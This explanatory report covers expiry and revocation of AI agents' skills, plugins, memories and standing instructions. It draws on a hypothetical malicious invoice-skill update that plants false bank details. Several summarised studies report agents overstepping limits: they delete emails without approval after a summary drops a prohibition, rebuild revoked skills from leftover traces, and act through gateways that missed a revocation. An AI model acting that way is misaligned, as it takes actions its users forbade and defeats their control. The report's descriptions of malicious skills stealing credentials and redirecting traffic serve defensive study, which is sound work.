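Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentioned facts such as an allergy or a medication in passing, then compressed the model's working memory of the conversation to a fifth of its size. The model recalled the facts 97% of the time with full memory and 0–1% of the time after compression. These percentages don't apply to stored memories, because the study tested a temporary cache. But stored memories may well be lost for the same reason, which is that nothing in the conversation distinguished the allergy from everyday requests until the user needed advice about medicine. In 99% of the failures the assistant asked the user to repeat the information, which is fairly safe, but an agent working unattended would have no user to ask.

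### What tests of forgetting have found

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests when chat assistants should ignore a memory. Each of its 500 cases pairs a question with a set of memories about the user. In 200 cases, some memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the memories record the user's beliefs or identity, but the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 are controls, in which the assistant needs the memories.

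Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories, 97.8% for beliefs and 16.5% for the controls. The first two rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2, the best model on these two measures, failed 4% of the time for unrelated memories and 59% for beliefs.

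The attempts to filter memories are more relevant to expiry. One filter passed on only memories worded similarly enough to the question. Making it stricter cut the average failure rate from 50% to 0% for unrelated memories and from 88% to 14% for beliefs, but raised it from 20% to 97% when the assistant needed the memory. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures when the assistant needed the memory rose only from 19% to 27%, but failures involving beliefs barely fell.

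Expiry dates would not have solved the problem PersistBench studies, because a memory that doesn't suit one question may be just what the next one requires. PersistBench recommends not storing inappropriate memories and considering whether each memory is relevant to the task. It did not test agents that use tools.

In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested the effect of removing outdated memories, using 530 questions about invented facts, many of which had changed or expired. Software labelled each memory as current or outdated and, for questions about the present, removed the outdated ones before the model answered. With perfect labels, this improved three models' accuracy by 17.5 to 23.4 percentage points. On a smaller set of questions, Vinayaka then made more and more of the labels wrong, until removal lowered accuracy by about 18 points. The models' break-even points,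 below which removal lowered accuracy, ranged from roughly 67% to 76% correct labels.

Removing a current fact by mistake was much worse than keeping an outdated one. At an error rate of 20%, removal still helped by 18 points when the errors were outdated facts left in, but by only 4.7 points when they were current facts taken out. An agent that guesses expiry dates for its own memories should therefore set them late rather than early, at least where an outdated memory can do little harm. Labelling doubtful memories and leaving them in the context is also risky, because wrong labels misled the model even when it could see every fact.

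Age is also a weak substitute for judging the content. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that timestamp rules usually put the current fact first if the timestamps are clean, but fail on the facts that change most and leave contradictory versions in the model's context. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared rules for limiting an agent's store to 50 memories during simulated household tasks. With ordinary records, the choice of rule made little difference. When Reddy added three records of failed attempts for every real one, discarding the oldest first cut the share of retrieved memories that were relevant from 15.8% to 3.8%. Under a rule that also considered whether the recorded attempt had succeeded, the share stayed at about 17%. Reddy designed the added records to expose this difference, and task success was similar under both rules.

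### When a prohibition expires

Automatic expiry is safe for permissions but dangerous for prohibitions. Suppose all of a company's standing instructions expire after 90 days, and the head of accounts tells the agents not to pay a supplier, Marlow Print, during an investigation into duplicate invoices. If the investigation lasts longer than that, the instruction lapses and the agents pay Marlow's next invoice, although nobody decided to resume payments. If a permission such as "pay Marlow up to £500 without asking" expired instead, the agents would become more cautious.

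Agents have lost prohibitions by accident when their software summarised a long conversation to save space. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the prohibition. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares summaries with and without the user's limits. The agents lost control 87% of the time when the summary omitted the limits, and never when it kept them. Neither study tested expiry dates, but a prohibition that expires before the task is finished leaves the agent in much the same position.

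Wang and colleagues found that storing such constraints separately from the summary preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% with ordinary summaries. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) also proposes carrying constraints over word for word. A company should keep its prohibitions on a separate list so that neither a summary nor a general expiry rule can remove them.

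Keeping every prohibition for ever also causes problems. In an experiment reported in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six memories but could check the sources of only two. One memory warned against reusing a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. The agents checked this memory in about a fifth of the episodes and followed the outdated warning in about three-quarters. When Nakayashiki made sure that one of the two checks went to the warning, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory made little difference, so agents probably won't question an old prohibition just because its review date has passed. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise memories that limit a possible course of action worked much better.

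A prohibition should therefore have a review date but no automatic expiry. If the date passes without a review, the rule stays in force and the software notifies the owner, then the owner's manager. The rule ends only when a named person withdraws it and records why. In the Marlow case, the supplier might wait too long for its money, but it can complain, and a late payment is easier to fix than a fraudulent one.

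The company has to identify prohibitions by their effect, because the wording can mislead. "Do not phone suppliers to confirm bank details" sounds like a restriction but removes a safeguard. If every instruction beginning "do not" were exempt from expiry, an attacker could use those words to make a malicious instruction permanent. Only prohibitions that a person has approved should be exempt.

Some items also combine a permission with a safeguard. The original invoice skill might have included a step to phone the supplier about any change of bank. If the whole skill expired, the agent might go on processing invoices without that step. Before setting an expiry date, the owner should ask what the agent could do after the item expired that it couldn't do before, and move any safeguard that would be lost into a separate record.

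### Frequent renewal and automatic approval

One objection to short lifetimes is that people will renew everything without reading it. If people had to renew each of the example company's 52 shared skills and plugins every fortnight, they would make about 1,350 decisions a year. Careless renewals could be worse than none, because the inventory would show a recent approval for an item that nobody had examined.

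The objection is right about renewals by people, and certificate authorities have largely stopped relying on them. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that the original 90-day lifetime was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand, which Let's Encrypt now recommends against. A program can renew a certificate after a machine has checked that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt currently accepts a check up to 30 days old, but by 2028 the limit will be seven hours, so almost every automatic renewal will need a new check, which can fail.

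A program could renew a skill's permission in the same way, after checking that nobody has revoked the skill, its hash matches the reviewed version's, it has a current owner and its human review isn't overdue. The malicious invoice update would have failed the hash check. With 14-day lifetimes and evenly spread expiry dates, about 14 of the 200 installations would have come up for renewal each day, so the first refusal would probably have come within hours of the update. If someone had acted on it, the company would have found the problem on day 0 or 1 instead of day 9.

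These checks can't show whether a skill is still useful or whether a memory is true. If a reviewer had approved the malicious version by mistake, the program would renew it every fortnight until someone revoked it. People therefore still have to review items, but much less often. Similarly, the CA/Browser Forum will eventually require certificate authorities to repeat domain checks after 10 days, but let them reuse other validated information for 398 days.

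If half of the company's 52 shared items can affect money, credentials or deletions, reviewing those quarterly and the rest yearly means 130 reviews a year, or about one every two working days, which a reviewer has time to do. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the item should lapse unless it is a prohibition. The company can also occasionally include a test item that should fail. If the reviewer renews it, the company needs to fix the reviews before shortening any expiry dates.

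## Revoking an installed skill or plugin

An expiry date eventually stops a malicious skill, but a company that learns of one should act the same day. By day 9 of the invoice case, the skill has had time to read files, change settings and influence payments. The steps below work for both skills and plugins, but they don't deal with the memories and standing instruction that the skill led to.

### Eight steps in order

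| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop running sessions | An open session keeps the skill's text even if someone deletes the files |
| 2. Block loading by hash and publisher | A sync or an update could otherwise put the skill back during the clean-up |
| 3. Preserve evidence | The next step destroys some of it |
| 4. Remove the files and cached copies | The block may not cover every copy, and someone may lift it by mistake |
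| 5. Replace exposed credentials | A skill that was still running could steal the new ones |
| 6. Undo changed settings and scheduled tasks | These outlast the skill, and the evidence helps to find them |
| 7. List outside effects | Nothing on the cleaned machines is adding to the list any more |
| 8. Notify users | The company now knows what happened and what each person has to do |

If the bank can still stop a payment, someone should call it immediately. Staff whose machines the company can't reach also need a short warning right away not to use the skill.

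Ending a session is the only sure way to clear the skill's text, which can survive even when Anthropic's Claude Code summarises the conversation. But work the session has already started elsewhere may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials passed to other agents among the things that survive a cancelled task. In the paper's small simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when the software only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority behind it. The action failed once the service due to carry it out was instructed to refuse it. The company should therefore suspend the agents' access to the payment system as well as ending their sessions. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends an emergency switch that stops all of an application's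 agent traffic.

The block in step 2 should name the malicious version's hash, 9c41, and not just the skill, so the company can bring back the earlier version if it passes a new review. Li and colleagues report that the Paperclip attacker put identical installation files in seven places, and one hash would have matched them all. Because an edited copy would have a different hash, the company should also block the publisher and any web address the skill takes instructions from. A publisher block is easy to get around, since no skill marketplace ties an account to a verified identity, but it stops the next update from the same account.

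*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should be unable to change a loaded skill during a session, and that software should verify any approved change before the next session. This would make it harder for a skill to evade a block on its hash by instructing the agent to rewrite the skill.

The company should collect evidence before removing a skill or plugin, because some uninstallers delete more than the program. According to a copy of Claude Code's command reference on Mintlify, uninstalling a plugin also deletes its data folder unless the user adds an option to keep it. Full copies from a few machines, plus hashes and logs from the rest, are probably enough. The company should store these copies where no agent can read them.

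Removing a skill or plugin has to include everything that came with it, such as a plugin's hooks and connections to outside services. Some copies of skills are easy to miss. In Claude Code, a skill's folder can be a link to files stored elsewhere, and deleting the link leaves those files in place. A project may also have a second working copy, called a worktree. Anthropic explains that if someone deletes the worktree's whole skills folder, recent versions of Claude Code load the skills from the main copy instead. Skills in a subfolder don't load until the agent works on a file there, so a check at the start of a session won't reveal them.

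The company should replace every credential the skill could have read, not just those the logs suggest it read. Li and colleagues note that programs often receive passwords through environment variables, which a script can read without appearing in the record of opened files. They also list cloud credentials, remote login keys and package publishing tokens among the targets of the Paperclip attack. *OpenPort Protocol* distinguishes rotation, in which the old key keeps working alongside the new one for a while, from revocation, which ends the old key immediately. Rotation avoids interruptions in routine maintenance, but a thief could keep using the stolen key during the overlap.

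New credentials should come from a clean machine and stay off affected ones until step 6 is complete. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, through which a project's settings could redirect the agent's traffic, including access tokens, to an attacker's server. If a setting like that were still in place, a new token would leak as soon as the agent used it. The quickest way to find such changes is to compare the current settings, hooks and scheduled tasks with a copy from before day 0.

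Some effects are beyond the company's control by this point. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nobody can recall information already delivered. The list of outside effects should therefore record how far each has gone. The bank may be able to stop a queued payment, and staff can correct a false entry in the supplier file. If bank details have leaked, the suppliers need to know.

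The final notice should give the skill's name and hash, the dates it was active, and what the recipient has to do. It should also ask anyone who finds another copy to report it before deleting it.

### Why delisting does not reach copies

Delisting a skill from a registry does not revoke the copies already installed. Li and colleagues sort the 19 threats in their survey into those the industry can reduce now, those that need a change to the skill specification, and those with no known solution. They put the survival of copies after a takedown in the last group, because an installed skill is just a copied folder and there is no mechanism for sending a revocation to it.

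Li and colleagues call for a revocation channel in the specification. This would help in products that implemented it, but it wouldn't reach a machine that stayed offline or text that someone had pasted into another file. That may be why they consider the problem open.

Their conclusion is about the skill format, and a company can do better on machines where it controls what the agent loads, but it has little research to guide it. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that only 72 dealt with agents' authority. These offered many ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to revoke it while the agent was in use.

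### Notices, blocklists and checks at each use

A company can send a notice to every installation as soon as it revokes a skill. It can instead have each installation regularly fetch a blocklist, signed so that the software can confirm who issued it. Or the software can check with a central service before each use that the skill is still allowed.

| | Pushed notice | Regular blocklist check | Check at each use |
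|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, if everything on the route works | Up to one full interval | Immediate at the next use |
| Offline work | The skill keeps working, and the notice has to wait | The skill keeps working until the list is too old | The skill stops, or runs without a check |
| Privacy | The sender needs an address for each installation | The server sees who fetched the list, but not which skills they have | The service sees who uses which skill, and when |
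| Service down | No notices arrive, and installations may not notice | Installations use their last list | Either every use stops or no use gets a check |

In the invoice case, 160 of the 200 installations check a blocklist once a day, at evenly spread times. Of these, 40 have stopped loading the skill after six hours, 80 after 12 hours and all 160 after 24 hours. The other 40 are offline and continue until they reconnect or the skill's permission expires. If permissions last 14 days and none of the 40 reconnect, about 20 could still load the skill a week later. Checking every hour would stop the 160 within an hour but make no difference to the 40.

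If the software checked for permission at each use, it could stop those 40 immediately by refusing to load the skill when it got no answer. But then nobody could use the skill offline, and a fault in the permission service would halt invoice processing at every office. If the software loaded the skill anyway, it would have the same soft-fail problem as the old certificate checks.

Pushed notices are fast, but the sender can easily mistake delivery for successful revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, a server queues the notice, the receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and the forbidden actions stop. A gateway here is a program that decides which of an agent's tool calls to allow.

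The researchers tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways, and the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so the revocation looked complete to the sender. Of 225 calls, 112 went to the four disconnected gateways, which let all of them through. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so the share that got through, almost half, doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

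Another test used a live agent, which could react to refusals. When the notice reached the gateways, the agent attempted 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When the notice didn't reach them, the agent made 344 calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because an agent that keeps getting refusals tends to give up sooner. Still, the company should count the revocation as complete on an installation only when that installation confirms that it refuses to load hash 9c41, not when it confirms receipt of the notice.

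A second delivery route doesn't necessarily make up for a failed notice. In the login software that Liu and colleagues used, a receiver could also request notices, but it couldn't collect one it had already acknowledged. A complete blocklist avoids this problem because each download includes every current revocation, even those an installation missed earlier. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, some of which had their notices suppressed, combining pushed notices with an independent way to catch up let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for regularly reading a log. The combination needed about eight messages per gateway instead of six, and it exceeded the researchers' limit on overhead when more of the notices failed.

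*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that even if an agent checks its authority at each use, a revocation may arrive after the check, so the service that carries out an action has to check again when it acts. This works for a credential, which the agent has to present. It works less well for a skill, because the payment system can check whether the agent may pay but usually can't tell whether the invoice skill led to the payment.

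A reasonable arrangement is a signed blocklist that every installation fetches daily, or immediately when it receives a push message. Each list needs a date so that an attacker can't pass off an old list as current. An installation whose list is more than a few days old should stop loading skills that can affect payments or credentials or delete data, but continue loading the rest. For payments, it is also worth checking before each use whether the skill has been revoked.

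### Whether an agent can rebuild a revoked skill

Even after the last copy of a skill has gone, an agent may be able to recreate it from traces left elsewhere. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 88 simulated attacks. In each, the skill had been removed from the agent's registry, but traces remained in places such as archives, old transcripts, memory records or tool descriptions. An attack succeeded only if the agent produced something lasting or usable, such as a saved program or a new registry entry, rather than just reading or discussing the old skill. Without a defence, all 88 attacks succeeded. This shows that removing the registry entry isn't enough, but because the researchers planted the traces, it doesn't show how often agents rebuild skills in ordinary use.

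The defence starts with a coordinated clean-up of six places, including the registry, the files, the memory store and the transcripts. The software prepares every removal before carrying any out, so it can back out if one fails. The agent may still read old material afterwards, but the software tracks anything derived from the revoked skill and checks it again before it can become permanent or usable. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded. In a separate set of 30 attacks modelled on earlier research, the number that succeeded fell from 30 to 6.

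These results probably overstate what the defence would prevent. When an action could also be part of ordinary work, the defence only records a warning and lets the action continue. In the separate set, it blocked nothing and issued 24 warnings, the same as the number of attacks that Shan and colleagues count as defeated. In the main test, which included 72 harmless cases as well as the attacks, it blocked about 13 cases and issued warnings in about 73, so blocking can account for at most about 13 of the 78 attacks that failed. The results look closer to a detection rate, and Shan and colleagues caution that warnings are not evidence of enforcement in a live system.

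The defence also lowered the success rate on 128 harmless tasks that resembled restoring a skill, from 84% to 74%. A more aggressive version lowered it to 19%. All the harmful effects were simulated, and the live responses came from a single supplier's model.

These results give the invoice company good reason to search for traces before restarting the agents, and to keep the evidence from step 3 where the agents can't access it. For the next few weeks, a person should also approve any new skill an agent writes for processing invoices.

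### Who may revoke, and how to correct a mistake

Revoking a skill can break other people's work, so each person's authority to revoke should extend only as far as their responsibility. Users can remove a skill from their own agents, and the company's security team can block it on all 200 agents. A registry can delist anything it hosts, and can disable installed copies in products that follow its blocklist. Publishers should be able to withdraw a skill from new users, but not to break work that already depends on it, as the removal of left-pad did. Anyone who obtained the key that signs the blocklist could disable every skill in the company, so each new list should need signatures from two people.

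In an emergency there may be no time to find a second person, so one person on call should be able to suspend a skill alone. A second person should then confirm or lift the suspension within, say, three days. If nobody has decided by then, a manager should take over the decision and the suspension should stay in place, for the same reason that other prohibitions shouldn't expire.

A scanner's warning can justify suspending a skill but is weak grounds for revoking it permanently. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) describes running NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, on his company's skills. It flagged 39 of them and advised against installing 15, almost all of which were official plugins from the agent's supplier. Churchill reports that it also misclassified a safeguard as an attack. The test covered only one company and did not use the scanner's language-model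 component, and official plugins can still have flaws. But if the company had let the scanner remove skills automatically, it would have lost much of its standard toolkit.

ClawHub now uses SkillSpector alongside VirusTotal and its own scanner, but the three rarely flag the same skills. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined their results for 67,453 skill versions. Of the flagged versions, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 0.69% by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things. If a registry acted on any flag, it would usually be relying on a single scanner, but it would hardly ever act if it waited for all three to agree. ClawHub passes the findings to a language model, which also considers the skill's history and gives a single verdict.

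False reports can be deliberate. A developer might report a competitor's skill, or an attacker might try to get a security skill revoked. A report should therefore include the skill's hash and the passage or behaviour at issue, so that someone else can check the claim.

Once the block is in place, the publisher should receive the same details and a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Before discussing the evidence, that person should confirm the publisher's identity through a channel other than the registry account, because if the invoice skill's update came from a hijacked account, a message from that account might be from the attacker.

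If the appeal succeeds and the files still match the reviewed version, lifting the block is enough. A corrected version needs a new review. The reversal reaches installations no faster than the revocation did, so with daily checks only 80 of them would have the skill back after 12 hours. The inventory should record the mistake and the hash, or the next scan may raise the same alarm and someone may revoke the skill again.

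### Work that depends on the skill

The accounts department still has invoices to pay on day 10. It can enter them by hand, or the company can review the old version (27be) again, pin it, and keep blocking the publisher's updates. Entering invoices by hand is slower but safer for the first few days, while nobody knows how the attacker got in.

Other skills and scheduled jobs may also rely on the revoked skill, and if they keep running, the agent may improvise the missing part. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a better approach in Zep, a system that writes skills from records of an agent's past tasks. When a person deletes one of those records, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and Zep schedules a repair. A company can do something similar by searching its other skills and jobs for the revoked skill's name and suspending any that need it. The search will miss a skill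 that describes the same step without naming the revoked skill, so the owners of related skills should check as well.

Suspending everything connected to the skill would go too far. Zhu and Wang consider work that has more than one source of authority, such as a payment run that handles both the skill's invoices and rent that the head of accounts approved separately. The rent payments can continue, but only after someone has explicitly linked them to that separate approval and confirmed that nothing in them depends on the skill. In the invoice case, this means taking the landlord's bank details from a copy of the supplier file made before day 0. Where the evidence is incomplete, Zhu and Wang's method returns "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as success. The company should hold any indeterminate payment until someone has phoned the supplier.

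## Revoking a memory or a standing instruction

After the company revokes the invoice skill, each of its 200 agents still has the six memories and the standing instruction that the skill led to. The company could block the skill by its hash when the software tried to load it, but memories usually reach the model through a search that picks a few records worded like the question. A standing instruction is often a single line in a file whose other lines the company wants to keep.

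### Deleting a memory or marking it invalid

Deletion is simple, because a search can't return a record that isn't in the store. It is also the better way to handle a request to erase personal details. But if an auditor asks why agent 17 paid a new bank account on day 8, the company may no longer have memory 1, which is part of the explanation. A mistaken deletion is also hard to reverse.

Soft revocation keeps the record and marks it as no longer valid, often with the dates between which it applied. Anyone can then look up which records applied at a given time, or restore one revoked by mistake. But every program that reads the store has to check the mark.

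The company can copy the records containing the false bank details to an archive that no agent can read, then delete them from the live store. This preserves the evidence without relying on a mark. It also suits Claude Code, which keeps memories as plain text files. Whoever removes a note should also remove its line from the index that loads in every session. Soft revocation is more useful when the agent itself has to answer questions about the past, such as what the payment limit was in June.

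### What five memory systems did with a revoked policy

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether memory systems enforce these marks. In eight of its nine scenarios, an old policy permits something harmful, such as letting a single reviewer approve a software release, and a new policy forbids it. The ninth uses a stored command to the agent, such as "grant access", instead of an old policy.

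The researchers put both records in the store and asked an ordinary question. They then passed the text of the records closest to the question to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The model saw no dates or revocation marks, as is normal when applications use these systems. Nine models attempted each scenario ten times, giving 810 trials for each configuration and defence.

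They inserted the records in two ways. In *direct insertion*, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. In *indirect insertion*, they described the change in ordinary text, and the system had to infer that the new policy replaced the old one.

| System and settings | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, default | Returned the old policy, ranked first. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials | Marked the old policy in 4 of 9 scenarios |
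| mem0, default | Withheld the old policy. No unsafe actions | Kept both policies and marked neither |
| mem0, filter switched off | Returned the old policy, ranked first. Agents took the unsafe action in 42.1% of trials | Kept both policies and marked neither |
| langmem, default | Deleted the old policy | Kept both policies and marked neither |
| cognee, default | Deleted the old policy | Kept both policies and marked neither |
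| Zep, default | Not possible | Marked the old policy in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from the application |

Revocation failed at three different points. mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded the revocation when they had to detect the change themselves. Zep recorded it but didn't expose the revocation mark to applications, so they couldn't filter by it. Graphiti recorded the revocation and exposed the mark, but its default search still returned the old policy.

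The 42.1% for mem0 was measured after the researchers switched off its default filter, which leaves out expired records. With the filter on, mem0 left out expired records in all 810 trials. The abstract's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too broad, but the paper's conclusion that no system enforces it in every case is accurate. The result with the filter off is still useful evidence about the cause, because mem0 ran on identical data both times. Switching the filter off changed 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model from safe to unsafe, and none from unsafe to safe.

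Shen and colleagues think the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute. They wrote the policies themselves, so a company's real policies might rank differently. The unsafe-action rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when nothing in the prompt opposed it and in 12.9% when the prompt forbade it, though the two groups of scenarios also differ in other ways. Graphiti's rate was only 10% with indirect insertion, which is closer to how agents usually acquire memories.

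Individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Newer models may be better at recognising a dangerous action, but they still couldn't identify the current policy from the text alone.

The next table shows how the six defence conditions performed on the two configurations that returned the old policy. Each row covers 1,620 trials with direct insertion.

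| Defence | How it works | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model receives whatever the search returns | 43.1% |
| Store filter | The search leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% |
| Prompt instruction | The prompt tells the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Software blocks an action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store filter and prompt instruction | Both of the above | 0% |
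| Guard | Software between the store and the agent withholds revoked or contradicted records | 0% |

The prompt instruction helped little because the model had to guess which facts had been replaced. The output filter would probably do worse in practice, since the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies in the test.

A filter also has to cover every agent that reads the store. In another test on Graphiti, a second agent independently checked what the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second chose it too in 96.3% of cases, because its own search also returned the old policy. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs, and using software to block dangerous commands did not change that rate. When a filter removed the old policy first, the rate fell to 2.2%.

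The store filter can't catch a new memory that an agent writes after following the old policy. When the researchers saved agents' unsafe decisions directly as current records, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on. The figure was 7.5% when Graphiti selected what to save, because it kept few of the decisions.

### Why provenance checks miss an outdated policy

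A provenance check establishes where a record came from and whether its source had the authority to create it. This works for the invoice skill's memories, because they came from a malicious update, but not for an outdated policy, because the organisation wrote and approved it. Nakayashiki makes the same distinction, noting that the link from a memory to its source stays correct even after a newer record has withdrawn the information in that source.

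The software therefore also needs to check whether the record is still valid when the agent retrieves it. For this, the inventory should record each item's status and what replaced it.

Suppose the company lowered its payment limit on 1 September, and an agent now has an invoice for £3,200. Its search returns these two memories:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Agents may pay invoices up to £5,000 without approval" | "Agents may pay invoices up to £500 without approval" |
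| Saved | 3 March | 1 September |
| Source | Head of accounts | Head of accounts |
| Provenance check | Passes | Passes |
| Status | Revoked on 1 September | Current |
| Validity check | Fails, so the software withholds it | Passes, so the agent receives it |

With only a provenance check, the agent receives both policies and may pay the invoice. The validity check passes only the £500 limit to the agent, which then requests approval.

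If the store had recorded no status, the guard could still compare the two texts. It looks for pairs of records that share at least 45% of the shorter record's main words and contain a sign of disagreement, such as different amounts, opposite terms or an extra "not". These two policies share most of their words but state different amounts, so the guard would withhold the older one. If it were unclear which was older, the guard would keep both and report the conflict. An earlier version used the search ranking to choose which record to withhold. On a store without dates or marks, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

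Comparing texts is much less reliable than reading a mark. With indirect insertion, the guard wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records across all configurations, and on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked ones. Unsafe actions on Zep fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and they rose slightly on Graphiti and cognee.

The guard could also withhold a prohibition. If the company had saved "Agents must not pay invoices from Marlow Print" in June, the guard would probably treat it as conflicting with the September payment limit and withhold it, because the two share several words and only one contains "not". Both rules are in force, and an agent that saw only the newer one might pay Marlow. This is another reason to keep prohibitions on a separate list that such comparisons can't affect.

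A better method is to label each fact with its subject, such as "payment limit", so that a new value automatically replaces the old one. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) compares two stores with the same facts, only one of which uses these labels. None of the 1,200 prompts from that store contained a superseded value, whereas 70.3% of those from the other store did. Most facts in the test were revised by design, so the difference would be smaller in a store where most facts never change.

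Checking whether a memory is still valid doesn't have to slow the agent down much. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a filter that removes superseded facts without calling a language model. Retrieval with the filter took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that used a model to judge the results.

*STALE* (2026) argues that retiring old facts when the agent saves new ones matters more than correcting them when it searches. Three of the five systems that Shen and colleagues tested support this, since a filter can't enforce a revocation that the store never recorded. But mem0 had recorded the revocation and still returned the old policy when its filter was off, so a company needs to both record revocations and filter searches. Ranking the current fact first isn't enough either. In *StaleBench*, two methods ranked the same fact first for every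 question, yet the accuracy of their answers differed by 29.5 points in one test and 65.6 in another.

### When a reader loses access

Sometimes a memory is still valid but one of its readers should no longer see it, for example because they have left the accounts department. The company then needs to revoke that person's access and keep the memory for everyone else.

*GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that share one memory store among many people. It contains 91 invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, in which facts and access rights change through ordinary messages. At 2,218 points in these histories, someone asks a question, and the test checks whether the assistant gives permitted answers, withholds protected information and treats deleted information as gone.

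None of the methods did well on all three. In the office histories, GPT-5.4 with the full history in its context answered 89.6% of legitimate questions correctly but broke the access rules in 33.9% of the relevant tests. When the search took account of who was asking and what they could see, violations fell to 19.9% and correct answers to 76.0%. In the medical histories, the same change cut correct answers from 91.4% to 37.1%, while violations stayed at about 11%.

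These violations include requests from people who never had access. *GateMem* gives no separate rate for people whose access was withdrawn, so it can't show how often withdrawing access fails. It also tests only what the assistant reveals, not whether the store still contains a deleted record.

These assistants had to learn about changes in access from conversation, but a company's software can look up the person's current rights in the staff directory before each search. It can then leave out anything the person is no longer allowed to read, so the model can't leak it. The software shouldn't rely on a memory such as "Priya works in accounts" to decide what Priya may see, because that memory can be out of date.

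### Finding every copy of a standing instruction

To revoke a standing instruction, the company has to remove it from every file that repeats it. Searching for the exact words will miss some copies. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that files for different agents often cover the same topics under different headings. For the invoice instruction, someone should search every instruction file in the inventory for "bank", "supplier" and "payment", and read each match.

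The agent's software can show which files it used. In Claude Code, the /memory command lists the instruction files loaded in a session, and a hook can log when and why each one loaded. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also keeps logs that can show which files it used.

The company can't assume that a new rule will override an old one the company overlooked. The next table compares how products handle conflicting rules, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, GitHub and Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files*.

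| Product | Which instruction takes precedence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None reliably. The model may follow either | An old rule may still apply after the company adds a new one |
| Codex | The one in the file closest to the working folder | An old rule in a subfolder overrides a new one for the whole project |
| GitHub Copilot | Personal instructions come first and the organisation's last | An employee's old rule overrides the company's new one |
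| Copilot's command-line version | No general order | An old rule may still apply after the company adds a new one |

Adding or deleting a whole instruction file can change which other instructions apply. In Codex, a file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, so deleting the override brings the older instructions back. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only where there is no CLAUDE.md. Adding a CLAUDE.md with one new rule could therefore switch off every rule in AGENTS.md, including prohibitions.

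### Correcting an instruction instead of deleting it

Correcting an outdated instruction is usually better than deleting it if the agent still needs guidance on the subject. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with three outdated instructions from real software projects, each left unchanged, corrected or omitted. Across 732 runs, the agents almost always completed the task.

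The outdated test command still caused wasted work. Agents tried it in 78 of 80 runs, and one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed about a third more tool calls than with the corrected command. Deleting the command didn't reduce that model's tool calls, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests itself. The other two outdated instructions caused no measurable increase in tool calls. No agent repaired the instruction file, so the company can't rely on agents to correct it.

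In the invoice case, the company should replace the instruction to prefer the bank details on an invoice. The new instruction should be to use the details in the supplier file and phone the supplier about any change.

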